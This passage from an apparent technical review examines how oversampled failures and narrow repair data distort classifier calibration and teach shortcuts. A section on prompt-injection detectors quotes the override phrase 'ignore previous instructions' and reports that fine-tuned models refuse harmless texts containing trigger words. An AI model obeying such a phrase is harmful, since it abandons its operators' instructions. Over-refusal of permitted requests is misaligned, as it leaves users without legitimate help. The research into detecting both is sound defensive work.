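The same thing happened with real data on ovarian tumors. Of 2,695 tumors in the training set, 518 were malignant, which gives a log *r* of 1.44. The balanced models overestimated the log-odds by 1.32 to 1.50 and ranked patients by risk no better than the original model. At a threshold of 0.5, they detected about 70–75% of cancers, up from about 30%, but correctly classified only about 74–78% of benign tumors, down from 96%. For the 674 test patients, this works out to a drop in accuracy from about 82% to between 73% and 77%. Detecting more cancers may well justify that drop, but lowering the original model's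 threshold had much the same effect without distorting its probabilities.

Refitting only the intercept on the original data removed nearly all of the average overestimate in the simulations. Models trained on artificial or copied cases also made predictions that were too extreme in both directions, and refitting the intercept couldn't fix this.

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets with more than 600,000 patients. For a logistic regression model of coronary artery disease, log *r* was 2.08 and the measured overestimates were 2.05 to 2.12. The Brier score rose from 0.089 to about 0.20. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. A study of delays in reaching hospital after a stroke, *External validation of machine learning models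 for predicting prehospital delay*, found a Brier score of 0.180 with SMOTE and 0.122 without it. Recalibrating the SMOTE model on patients from a second hospital lowered its score to 0.123, which is no better than the score without SMOTE.

More flexible models often depart from the formula. One of Andersen and colleagues' models used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, to predict death within 48 hours in intensive care. With log *r* at 3.03, the model overestimated by 3.16 after undersampling, but by only 0.91 after copying the rare cases and 0.36 after SMOTE. A likely reason is that a flexible model can fit the copied cases almost individually, without raising its predictions much for other patients.

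Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, also found only mild damage when tree-based models were trained on oversampled data. Across five datasets, average calibration error rose from 0.052 to 0.064 with copied cases and to 0.061 with SMOTE. The error rose steadily with the amount of artificial data, while standard measures of ranking and classification stayed flat or improved slightly.

In Liu's tests, the standard correction raised the calibration error of gradient boosting models trained with SMOTE from 0.090 to 0.096, and on one dataset the error more than doubled. Liu attributes this to SMOTE creating new inputs, which changes the mix within the rare label that the formula assumes is constant. The original damage was small, so the models may also have learned only part of the shift, in which case subtracting all of log *r* would overcorrect. Learning a new mapping from scores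 to probabilities on held-out data cut the error to 0.026.

Generated failures resemble SMOTE's artificial cases in both respects, so developers should measure the shift on ordinary held-out data before correcting it, rather than assume it equals log *r*.

### When the shift is not the same everywhere

Targeted samples change both how common a label is and which texts occur within it. *Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2013) shows that the derivation still works if the sampling depends on the input. The log-odds for a review *x* then change by *b*(*x*), the log of the ratio of the sampling rate for positive reviews with that text to the rate for negative ones.

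Suppose that 200 of the original 10,000 reviews contain indirect negation, half of them positive, and that all 2,500 added positive reviews contain it too. Among reviews with indirect negation, the odds of a positive label go from 100/100 to 2,600/100, so *b*(*x*) is log 26, or about 3.3. Among the other 9,800 reviews, the odds don't change, so *b*(*x*) is zero. A model that can recognize indirect negation can confine the shift to reviews that contain it, but a model that can't will spread the shift over all reviews.

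Confining the shift to the slice of negated reviews protects ordinary reviews but can make predictions within the slice badly wrong. The classifier would assign a 74% probability of being positive to a negated review whose actual chance is 10%. Testing it on a control slice of complaints with the same phrasing would reveal this error.

Adding individual mistakes to the training data causes a further distortion, even when the added labels are balanced overall. Suppose a model gives each of 100 similar reviews a 90% probability of being positive, and 90 of them are. If developers triple the ten it got wrong, the data contains 90 positive reviews and 30 negative ones, and the model's best estimate falls to 75%. With nine copies of each mistake, it would fall to 50%. Every label is correct, but the mistakes are overrepresented. The model could learn something useful from the copies if it could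 tell those ten reviews apart from the rest, but otherwise it would only become less confident.

Fithian and Hastie use an extreme version of this selection to reduce the computation needed for training. They keep each example with a probability equal to the error of a preliminary model's prediction, which is 0.1 for a positive review scored at 0.9 and 0.9 for a negative review with the same score. If the preliminary model's probabilities are right, the kept examples are half positive and half negative for every kind of input. A new model trained on them alone would therefore learn to predict 50% for every input, so Fithian and Hastie add the preliminary model's log-odds back afterward. This correction works because they know exactly how they selected the examples, which developers who gather failures by hand rarely know.

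A simpler way to avoid both problems is to label everything collected for a slice and keep the cases the model got right, in their natural proportions. But selecting mistakes doesn't always cause measurable harm. Participants in a study by He and colleagues selected mistakes, and clean accuracy didn't fall.

Developers who know which features changed can correct the shift separately for each group. In the example above, they would subtract log 26 inside the slice and nothing outside it. Tasche (2023), in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*, proves a general version of this rule for cases where the labels and a few features change in frequency, but the distribution of the other features given those labels and features stays the same. *Neural Prior Estimation* (2026) proposes learning, during training, a correction that varies with the input. But the slice and the added samples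 may both be too varied for a simple rule. For example, generated reviews with indirect negation could be shorter than real ones or mention food more often.

No correction of this kind is reliable if the model is too simple for the data. Fithian and Hastie illustrate this with an invented disease. Eating oatmeal raises the risk for the 10% of people with a family history and lowers it for everyone else, but the model allows only a single effect for oatmeal. The estimated effect is to multiply the odds of disease by about 4 when the model is fitted to the whole population, but by 0.44 when it is fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people. Correcting the intercept doesn't undo this reversal, because sampling by label changes which people have the most influence on the fit.

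### How far fine-tuning moves the model

The formula describes the result of training to completion, and a short round of fine-tuning may stop well before that. In *Effect of class proportion shifts on classifier curvature*, Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026) raised one class from 10% to 19% of the training data for ten-class image classifiers, then updated only the output layer for 60 steps. The formula predicts that the log-odds of that class would rise by 0.747, but on new images of that class they rose by an average of 0.007.

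The classifiers already gave the correct label an average probability of 0.997 on training images of the more frequent class. Their average predicted probability for that class over a training batch was therefore 0.1898, nearly equal to its new share of 0.19. Each training step changes the output's constant term in proportion to the gap between these two numbers, so each step changed it very little.

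Added failures create a much larger gap because the model gets them wrong. Suppose that half of a batch consists of positive reviews that the model scores at 0.1, while the other half is balanced and well fitted. Then 75% of the batch is positive, but the average prediction is only 0.30. This gap of 0.45 raises the constant term, and therefore every review's score, until the model learns a feature that separates the failures from the rest. How much of the shift remains after that depends on the model and the length of training, so Bolshim and Kugaevskikh's tiny effect doesn't show that the shift will be small when fine-tuning on mistakes.

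Changing how often each label appears in a large language model's fine-tuning data can affect its predictions on other tasks. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on toxicity data labeled product reviews "neutral" more often than one fine-tuned on movie reviews whose only labels were positive and negative. The effect of raising the share of negative examples in one training set from about 20% to 50% depended on the test dataset.

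### Tripling the failures of a safety judge

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, describe a repair that did a lot of damage by oversampling failures. They fine-tuned a language model to grade chatbot replies in mental health, companionship and coaching conversations on six scales from 0 to 5. One scale measures whether the chatbot gives safe advice, and another whether it keeps healthy boundaries with the user instead of encouraging dependence. A composite score combines all six.

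The model needed to get better at spotting failures, meaning replies that should score below a critical threshold on a safety scale. Failures made up only about 17% of the items, so Keeman and Keeman tripled their number. But 92% of the failures involved advice or boundaries, so boundary failures rose from 17% to 36% of the training data and advice failures from 6% to 13%, giving an *r* of about 2.7 for boundaries and 2.3 for advice. If the grades were only pass or fail, the model would now assign a probability of about 54% to a reply with a 30% chance of being a boundary failure.

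Keeman and Keeman then trained another version in which they oversampled only the rarer failures that involved neither advice nor boundaries. They measured agreement with the target grades using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for none:

| | Before fine-tuning | All failures tripled | Only rarer failures oversampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on advice | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
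| Agreement on boundaries | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.735 |
| Agreement on the composite | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Share of failures caught | 22% | 37% | 49% |

Tripling everything helped the model catch more failures but made it too harsh on advice and boundaries. The more selective version caught even more failures with fewer extra copies, and it raised the composite score well above its starting point. Scores on advice and boundaries recovered only partly and remained slightly below the base model's.

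Keeman and Keeman tried adjusting the finished model's scores, but this recovered only about 16% of the composite gap and didn't help the model catch more failures. Adding back a fixed amount would have been enough if the tripling had only lowered every grade equally. The model had also started to rank replies in the wrong order, and its harshness varied with context. Advice grades were about 1.3 points too low late in conversations and during crises, whereas boundary grades were harshest early on. This looks more like a *b*(*x*) that varies between inputs than a single log *r*.

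Keeman and Keeman attribute some of the model's harshness on advice to a separate change that made it better at flagging crises. The final version kept most of that improvement and still recovered most of the lost agreement, so the oversampling was probably the main cause.

The target grades are a weakness of the study because greater agreement with them doesn't necessarily mean better clinical judgment. They are a weighted blend of scores from three commercial language models, with weights based on the ratings of one psychologist, who also helped design the scales. Keeman and Keeman also measured agreement on all 3,000 replies, apparently including those used for training, so the gains may be smaller on new conversations. The fall in agreement on advice is more striking because it happened even with the training examples included.

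## How narrow training data teaches patterns that are too broad

A classifier can learn the wrong rule from added data even when the labels are correct and the proportions are sensible. One sentiment model labeled "Alice practices Islam daily" as negative. To fix this, developers might add several hundred neutral sentences containing religious words. These samples are meant to teach the model that religion by itself expresses no sentiment, but they also fit a simpler rule that any sentence with a religious word is neutral. A model that learns the simpler rule will mislabel "I love Islam" as neutral. Khani and Ribeiro (2023) give this example in *Collaborative Development of NLP models* and call such a rule a shortcut.

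This can happen in a model that adds up evidence word by word, because the added data change the odds of each label. Suppose the original data contain 100 sentences with religious words, 40 of them neutral and 30 positive, and developers add 300 neutral ones. The ratio of neutral to positive among these sentences rises from 40/30 to 340/30, a factor of 8.5. If the old model gave "I love Islam" a 0.85 probability of being positive and 0.12 of being neutral, the odds of neutral against positive rise by the same factor, from 0.14 to 1.2, and the prediction changes from positive to neutral.

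A constant correction can't solve this problem. Subtracting log 8.5 from the neutral score of every sentence with a religious word would correct the prediction for "I love Islam", but it would also undo the repair. To get both kinds of sentence right, the model has to learn that "love" still affects the label when "Islam" is nearby, and none of the added samples shows this.

A model trained on narrow samples can also learn a pattern that is too narrow. In language inference, "All cats like tuna" implies "All small cats like tuna". A model trained on many such pairs may conclude that a general statement always implies a more specific one, but "Some cats like tuna" does not imply "Some small cats like tuna". Or it may learn only the template "all X, all small X" and miss that "All animals eat" implies "All cats eat".

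### How a correct sample can mislead a linear model

When several rules fit the training data equally well, the training method determines which one the model ends up with. Raghunathan and colleagues' example with true weights of 1 and 0 shows how that can go wrong. Raghunathan and colleagues study linear models with more weights than training examples, so that many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. They assume that training finds the minimum-norm solution, which is the setting with the smallest sum of squared weights:

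minimize θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θ_d², subject to *x*ᵢ · θ = *y*ᵢ for every training example *i*

Here θ is the list of *d* weights, *x*ᵢ holds the features of example *i*, and *y*ᵢ is its correct output. The minimum-norm solution gives no weight to a feature that never varies in the training data. If two features always have equal values, it splits the weight equally between them.

In the example, adding a sample with features (1, 1) and output 1 moves the estimated weights from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The true weights (1, 0) also fit this sample, but their squares add up to 1 instead of 0.5. As a rough analogy, the first feature could stand for indirect negation and the second for a mention of eggs. If every added complaint is about eggs, the samples give no way to tell which of the two makes a review negative, and each gets half the weight.

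If the two features vary independently around zero among ordinary inputs, with variances of 1 and 8, the expected squared error is:

- before the repair: 1 × (1 − 0)² + 8 × (0 − 0)² = 1
- after the repair: 1 × (1 − 0.5)² + 8 × (0 − 0.5)² = 2.25

Overall, the weights are closer to their true values than before. But half of the remaining error is now in the weight for the feature that varies most, where it harms predictions more.

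Raghunathan and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the change for any number of features and samples:

old error − new error = *v*ᵀΣ*v* + 2*w*ᵀΣ*v*

Σ is the covariance matrix of ordinary inputs, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The original data left part of the true weights undetermined. The vector *v* is the portion of that part that the added samples determine, and *w* is the portion that remains undetermined. In the example, *v* is (0.5, 0.5) and *w* is (0.5, −0.5).

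The first term, the benefit of learning *v*, is never negative and here equals 2.25. The second term can be negative and here equals −3.5, for a net loss of 1.25. The second term is negative here because the old model had two errors that canceled. Leaving out *v* made the weight on eggs too low by 0.5, and leaving out *w* made it too high by 0.5, so the weight happened to be right. The added sample corrected only the first error, so nothing canceled the second.

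The theorem also leads to three conditions, any one of which guarantees that added data won't increase the error on ordinary inputs:

- All features vary equally and independently. With both variances at 1, the repair lowers the error from 1 to 0.5.
- The original and added samples together determine every weight. A second added sample with features (0, 1) and output 0, which mentions eggs without the negation, would bring the error down to zero.
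- There is a single added sample, and it points along an eigenvector of Σ, a direction in which inputs vary independently of all the others. A sample with features (1, 0) would do here, since it contains the negation without the eggs.

Developers can't choose how ordinary inputs vary, but they can influence the other two conditions by varying what appears alongside the pattern they want to teach.

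The second condition also helps explain why adversarial training reduced accuracy less as the training set grew, because more data leave fewer weights undetermined. This trend is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it, since a larger training set would also reduce other kinds of error. Raghunathan and colleagues tested image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labeled photographs. One form of adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, and another lowered it to 84.0%. The effect also depended on how the images were changed, as training on randomly rotated and shifted images raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.1%. Their remedy for the cases where accuracy fell, robust self-training, limits how far the new model departs from the old one.

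### Two correct samples that combine into a wrong rule

Khani and Ribeiro apply the same minimum-norm assumption to a repair. They use the word "concept" for the behavior that a user wants to teach, such as the neutrality of plain statements about religion. In their example, inputs have three features, and the first two are always equal for inputs that belong to the concept. The training data contain one sample from the concept, (1, 1, 0), and one original sample, (0, 1, 1), both with output 2.

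Their system then finds a third input on which a model of the concept alone and the combined model disagree, and asks the user for its correct output. If the user answers that (0, 0, 1) has output 0, the three samples leave only one possible set of weights, (0, 2, 0). The other models can be compared with it:

| Training samples | Weights | Output for (0, 0, 1) | Output for (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
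| Original only | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Concept only | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Both | (2/3, 4/3, 2/3) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Both, plus the user's answer | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The combined model fits both of its samples perfectly but is wrong on both new inputs. Khani and Ribeiro discuss the first, (0, 0, 1), which belongs to the concept. A model trained on the concept alone gets it right, but adding the original data makes the prediction wrong. The second input, (1, 0, 0), lies outside the concept. The original model got it right and the repair made it wrong, which is the kind of interference that worries someone making a repair. Adding the correct answer for one more input, which neither sample covered, fixed both errors.

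They also tested a real classifier with deliberately narrow samples. The concept was product reviews containing the phrase "battery life" or "my skin", and the base model was a version of BERT trained on reviews containing the word "install". In the biased subset of the concept, every battery review was positive and every skin review was negative. One version of the repair used only random reviews from this subset. Another started with 10 reviews from the subset and added 50 more over five rounds, chosen where the model disagreed with a small model of the concept. Both used the same number of reviews:

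| | Accuracy on the biased subset | Accuracy on the whole concept |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 86.7% | 82.6% |
| More reviews from the biased subset | 98.6% | 80.7% |
| Reviews chosen by disagreement | 94.9% | 94.5% |

With plain data collection, accuracy rose by nearly 12 points on reviews like the added ones and fell by 1.9 points on the concept as a whole. The fall is weak evidence of harm, because Khani and Ribeiro give margins of ±1.7 and ±1.6 for the two figures. But a developer who tested only on reviews like those used for training would have wrongly expected a large gain on the whole concept. The last row shows that the base model could learn the whole concept from the same number of reviews, so the problem was the choice of reviews rather than the model.

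Khani and Ribeiro manipulated the training data directly, so their test is better evidence about the cause than most studies of shortcuts. The test is also artificial, because they built a perfect link between product and label into the samples. The data added in real repairs usually contains weaker, unplanned links.

### Counterfactually augmented data

Around 2020, many researchers hoped to prevent shortcuts with counterfactually augmented data, which people produce by making the smallest edit to a training example that changes its label. For instance, one example pairs a picture caption that mentions two children eating a pizza with the sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something", which follows from the caption. Changing "eating" to "drinking" makes the sentence contradict the caption. Since nothing else changes, the model should learn that only the verb matters.

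*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) points out that this last inference is wrong, because the rest of the sentence does matter. Changing "two children" to "three children" would also produce a contradiction. But when the training edits change only verbs, "two children" appears equally often with both labels, so the number seems irrelevant.

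Joshi and He show this in a linear model with reliable clues, whose relation to the label never changes, and misleading clues, whose relation to it can change after training. The model learns to ignore the misleading clues if the edits alter all the reliable ones, but if they alter only some, it also ignores the reliable clues left unedited. Suppose both kinds of clue are equally strong overall and the edits cover a quarter of the strength of the reliable ones, measured by their squared average values. On new data where the misleading clues carry no information, the model's squared distance from the ideal predictions rises from about 0.17 without the edits to 0.30 with them.

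They then tested the idea on language inference. Every training set had 1,400 sentence pairs. One contained only ordinary pairs, and each of the others contained 700 ordinary pairs and 700 edited versions of them, with a single type of edit. These were the accuracies on edited test pairs, averaged over five random seeds:

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed quantities | Changed negation |
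|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| With replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| With inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |

Training on inserted words raised accuracy on that type of edit by 4 points and lowered accuracy on changes of negation by 14. The size of the training set stayed the same, so this experiment comes close to isolating the mechanism. The comparison with ordinary data is imperfect because 1,400 separate pairs cover more situations than 700 pairs and their edited copies. Comparing the two edited sets avoids this problem, and training on each gave higher accuracy on its own type of edit and lower accuracy on the other's. Training on a third set, whose edits replaced whole phrases and therefore varied more, lowered accuracy by at most about 3 points on any type.

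The damage was much smaller when the edits made up a small part of the data, as they would in most repairs. Joshi and He replaced 683 of the 9,427 training examples in a dataset of yes-or-no questions with edited ones. Training on negation edits raised accuracy on negation edits from 62.6% to 72.9% and lowered accuracy on two other types of edit by about 2 to 3 points, which is not much more than the variation between random seeds. Training on edits that replaced words raised accuracy on all five types tested.

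The edits also introduced a new shortcut. People often turn a sentence into a contradiction by adding "not", so negation words appeared with the label "contradiction" even more often in the edited language-inference data than in the ordinary data. One test appends the words "and false is not true", which add a negation without creating a contradiction. Accuracy on this test was 57.5% after training on ordinary pairs and 49.6% after training on edited ones. On natural examples that contained a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs and 55.7% after training on edited ones.

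These results help explain why *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found no generalization benefit from edited examples, and found that they could make models less robust to challenge examples. In Joshi and He's tests on a second language-inference dataset, edited data beat ordinary data only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. RoBERTa, a better pretrained model than the older BERT, scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data, while BERT did about equally well with both. Using more types of edit in a training set of the same size raised accuracy.

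Later work supported the point about variety. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) generated looser edits that rewrote more of each movie review. In most tests on data from other sources, training on these edits worked better than training on minimal edits written by people. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) notes that counterfactual data had lowered accuracy on ordinary test data in earlier work, but training on its own 20,892 generated examples for matching images with captions raised that accuracy.

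A version of the "I love Islam" problem occurs in content moderation. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) compared detectors of sexism and hate speech trained with and without edited posts. Many of the edits changed the words that refer to a group of people, since this is an easy way to make a hateful post harmless. On test posts that mention such groups, a BERT model trained with edited posts flagged 37% of the harmless posts as sexist, compared with 16% for a model trained without them. It also missed fewer of the sexist posts, 33% instead of 64%.

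A change in label proportions may explain some of this, but probably not much. Sexist posts made up 44% of the original training data and 50% of the mixture, so *r* is only 1.3. In most tests where the type of edit clearly mattered, edits to the group words produced the most false alarms, and mixing in other kinds of edit reduced them. This fits the idea that the model came to rely too heavily on those words.

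In one exception, edited data lowered the BERT model's false alarms from 24% to 8% on a set of test cases written to probe hate-speech detectors. For example, the model no longer flagged "I absolutely adore Muslims". Sen and colleagues suggest that the edits to this training dataset included many changes to emotional words, which would have taught the model that such words still affect whether a sentence about Muslims is hateful.

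### Trigger words in safety classifiers

Many recent examples come from detectors of prompt injection, which is text written to make a language model abandon its instructions. Companies place these detectors in front of the model to block such text. A typical attack contains a phrase like "ignore previous instructions". If "ignore" is common in the training attacks and rare in the harmless training requests, a detector can reach a low training loss by treating the word itself as a sign of attack.

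*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) tests for this problem with NotInject, a control set of 339 harmless sentences that each contain one to three trigger words common in attacks. ProtectAIv2, a leading open detector at the time, blocked the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" It let through 56.6% of the NotInject sentences, compared with 86.2% of ordinary harmless text. Three other open detectors let through less than 6% of NotInject, but they also blocked about two thirds or more of ordinary harmless text, so trigger words can't be their main problem.

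Li and Liu then trained a detector of their own and repaired it twice. First they added 435 generated attacks in formats that were rare in the training data, such as emails, tables and log files. After finding that this made false alarms on NotInject more common, they added harmless sentences built around trigger words and retrained from scratch:

| Training data | Attacks caught | Ordinary harmless text passed | NotInject passed |
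|---|---|---|---|
| Basic data | 70.2% | 78.5% | 75.2% |
| With 435 attacks added | 76.0% | 81.4% | 64.3% |
| With 500 harmless sentences as well | 80.6% | 82.2% | 74.6% |
| With 1,000 harmless sentences as well | 77.4% | 85.7% | 87.3% |
| With 2,000 harmless sentences as well | 71.1% | 86.0% | 92.6% |

The first repair improved both of the usual measures, but the detector blocked 37 more of the 339 NotInject sentences. Label proportions can't explain this, since the 435 added attacks raised the number of attacks in the data by less than 3%, and the detector became less likely to block ordinary harmless text. Chance in the choice of test sentences is also unlikely to explain it. Even if the new detector had fixed all 84 of the old one's mistakes on NotInject, it would have had to make 121 new ones, and the one-sided McNemar's test would give a *p*-value of about 0.006. But Li and Liu don't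 report repeated training runs, so some of the drop in accuracy could come from ordinary variation between runs.

The second repair had the opposite drawback. Going from 500 to 2,000 harmless sentences with trigger words raised accuracy on NotInject by 18 points, but the share of attacks caught fell by more than 9 points. Training on many harmless sentences with "ignore" probably weakens a clue that does help to catch attacks. Li and Liu chose 1,000 sentences, which gave the best average of the three measures.

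Their explanation for the first loss of accuracy is plausible but partly inferred. They show that ProtectAIv2 gives the word "ignore" a very high attention weight, a number that indicates how strongly the network draws on a word, but such weights are an uncertain guide to what determines a prediction. They have better evidence for their own detector, which classified some entries in its vocabulary as attacks when they fed it each one separately, although a single word can't be an attack. This shows that those words alone were enough to trigger the finished detector. To show that the 435 attacks strengthened the link between those words and the attack label, they would have needed a second set of attacks in the same formats but without the trigger words.

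Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, isolated the role of the words more carefully in finished detectors. They took 113 harmless prompts with three trigger words each, removed those words and tested the prompts again:

| Detector | Blocked with trigger words | Blocked without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
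| PromptGuard2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Trigger words accounted for more than half of ProtectAIv2's false alarms and almost none of Deepset's. This comparison is more reliable than Li and colleagues' main figure, a rise of up to 50 points in false refusals, because that figure compares ordinary harmless prompts with a different set that contains trigger words. Other differences between the two sets may contribute to the rise.

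Li and colleagues also tested language models fine-tuned to resist attacks without a separate detector. The results for trigger words were mixed. On the 113 prompts, an unmodified Llama 3 model refused 7%, and the fine-tuning methods StruQ and SecAlign raised this to 12% and 16%, respectively. With Mistral, StruQ raised refusals from 3% to 15%, but SecAlign lowered them to zero.

The position of a question had a much larger effect. Injected instructions often come late in a prompt, so Li and colleagues put two unrelated, harmless exam questions into one prompt. The Llama 3 model fine-tuned with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second ones, while the unmodified model refused 0.5% and 4%. Fine-tuning therefore caused the increase, but Li and colleagues didn't retrain with attacks placed elsewhere in the prompt, so the comparison doesn't show which property of the training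 data was responsible. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) notes a similar gap in research on detectors, where no earlier study had controlled both the position of instructions and the attack vocabulary while also keeping whole types of attack out of training.

Other studies infer the mechanism from patterns of error. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned with StruQ refused about 70% of harmless texts with trigger words, including documentation that begins "To ignore whitespace differences in git diff". Models fine-tuned with SecAlign refused 3–7% of such texts on general subjects but 45–65% of those that also used security terms. The paper concludes that SecAlign had taught the models to react to the combination of trigger words and security terms, which is reasonable, though the test used only 61 texts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the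 openly harmful words from harmful training requests, leaving neutral phrasing. In the model's internal representations, the harmless questions it refused were closer to this phrasing than the ones it answered. This correlation does not establish whether the phrasing caused the refusals.

Some current safety classifiers make far fewer of these mistakes. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several on NotInject. The worst affected, Granite, blocked 1.8% of sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.5%, and two other classifiers blocked nothing. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 4% on a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?" However, a general safety classifier may block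 few NotInject sentences only because it doesn't check for injections. In Li and Liu's tests, Llama Guard 3 allowed 99.7% of NotInject sentences but caught only 28% of attacks.

The most careful training experiment on this problem comes from Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*. They trained two kinds of detector with and without harmless prompts that resemble attacks. They used five random seeds for each version and kept all other settings the same. They measured false alarms on 600 harmless prompts written for the benchmark and 872 prompts about security and similar topics from public collections.

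The added prompts nearly eliminated false alarms on the 600 purpose-written prompts, with no measurable loss on ordinary test data. But most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained, even after adding more samples of the same kind. For the detectors trained without the extra prompts, no decision threshold kept false alarms on the public prompts at or below 10% while maintaining good overall detection.

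This experiment isolates the effect of the added prompts but doesn't show what the detectors learned from them. Shire and Kim's interpretation is that the detectors rely on surface features that harmless text shares with attacks. In their analysis, injection-like structure was the main cause of the false alarms, and a prompt's source had a smaller, separate effect. They didn't test whether adding harmless prompts from the public collections would have closed the gap.

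## Producing samples that do not create new errors

To build a repair set, developers decide which failures to cover, where to get samples, how to check them and how many to add. A poor choice in any of these can lower accuracy on other inputs. When He et al. added automatic paraphrases of failures in language inference, overall accuracy fell 7 points, but it did not fall when people labeled the new sentences.

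### Choosing which failures to cover

A model's individual mistakes are a poor guide to what it needs to learn, because some come from chance or wrong labels. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, therefore looked for mistakes that have something in common. They used CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. For each class, they fitted a linear classifier that predicts from an image's numbers *x* whether the original model labels the image correctly. Its score is:

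*h*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*

The weight vector *w* points from likely mistakes toward likely correct predictions, so images with the most negative scores are the most likely to be misclassified. If the scores also separate mistakes from correct predictions on images not used to fit *w*, the classifier's mistakes on that class follow a consistent pattern.

CLIP also embeds text, so the same weights can score captions that describe possible failures. Jain and colleagues take the embedding of a specific caption, such as "a photo of a white cat on the grass", subtract the embedding of "a photo of a cat", and score the difference. For one image classifier, this method identified white cats on grass and black dogs as hard cases.

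The method was also tested on a known weakness, using a model trained to tell old faces from young ones on data in which most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images that the method flagged as mistakes. However, the method finds only one direction per class, so it can miss a second weakness.

### Labeling where two models disagree

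A description such as "white cat on the grass" names a slice but doesn't show which similar inputs need a different label. CoDev, Khani and Ribeiro's system for repairing text classifiers, searches for those inputs while the user is still labeling. It trains two models. A small local model learns only the user's concept, such as the neutrality of plain statements about religion. A global model learns the original data and all the concepts together. The loop has four steps:

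1. The user supplies a few labeled examples of the concept.
2. GPT-3 generates similar sentences from a prompt that favors examples on which the local and global models disagree most.
3. The user looks at new sentences with high disagreement, rejects those outside the concept and labels the rest.
4. Both models train on the new labels, and the loop repeats until it finds no more disagreements.

When the local and global models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so each label corrects an error. In a trial on sentiment and Islam with only four participants, the global model got "Alice practices Islam daily" wrong, while the local model wrongly labeled "Alice is a radical Islamist" as neutral. Correcting the local model's mistake teaches the system where the concept ends. The remaining disagreements moved closer to that boundary with each round, until users could no longer decide on the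 right label.

The local and global models can also agree and both be wrong, so CoDev shows some sentences on which they agree, but less often as the local model improves. After each repair, it compares the new global model with the local models of earlier concepts and collects more labels if it finds new disagreements. It protects the original behavior in a similar way, by retraining on the original examples where the new global model differs most from the old one.

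Khani and Ribeiro tested whether one repair damages another, using the duplicate-question data whose inconsistent labels had caused problems for He and colleagues. They chose pairs of concepts that Ribeiro and Lundberg had already repaired with their system, AdaTest. In one pair, the first concept was that a word means the same as "not" plus its opposite, and the second was that adding a modifier changes a question's meaning.

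For each system, Khani and Ribeiro trained one model on samples for the first concept and another on samples for both. They then generated new examples of the first concept and labeled 50 on which these two models disagreed:

| Concepts | CoDev: broken | CoDev: fixed | AdaTest: broken | AdaTest: fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated opposites, then modifiers | 7 | 5 | 24 | 2 |
| Synonyms, then "less X" as "more of the opposite" | 9 | 20 | 18 | 18 |

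The remaining examples were invalid, outside the concept or too unclear to label. Teaching the model about modifiers with AdaTest's samples clearly damaged what it had learned about opposites. With CoDev's samples, damage and benefit were about equal in the first pair, and the second pair had a net benefit.

These counts don't show how often the second concept changed a prediction, because all 50 examples were sentences on which the models disagreed. If one system's models disagreed on 1% of sentences and the other's on 10%, the table would look the same. CoDev started from AdaTest's finished samples and added more, so some of its advantage may come from the extra labels.

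In another experiment, Khani and Ribeiro selected examples from an existing collection by disagreement between two models, by one model's uncertainty or at random, with the same number of labels for each method. When a model learned two language-inference concepts together, its average accuracy was 91.9% with disagreement, 91.6% with uncertainty and 89.6% with random selection. On four categories of product review, the figures were 88.2%, 87.9% and 87.6%. Disagreement therefore worked better than random selection but only slightly better than uncertainty, which doesn't require a second model.

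### Real, generated and edited images

Once developers know what to cover, they can collect real examples or generate artificial ones. Jain and colleagues tried both. They first added the 100 real images that their method scored as hardest in each of 20 broad classes. Overall accuracy rose from 69.6% to 72.0%, compared with 71.2% when the added images were chosen at random. The hard images also gave the largest gain on groups underrepresented in the original data.

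Jain and colleagues used captions of a CIFAR-10 classifier's failures to generate 100 images per class, then retrained the classifier's last layer with these images. Accuracy on the hard images improved, but overall accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.8%. Images generated from plain captions such as "a photo of a cat" also lowered overall accuracy, to 78.4%, so more than half of the loss may come from using generated images at all, and the rest from targeting. The experiments with real and generated images used different datasets and training procedures, so we can't tell from them how much safer real images are.

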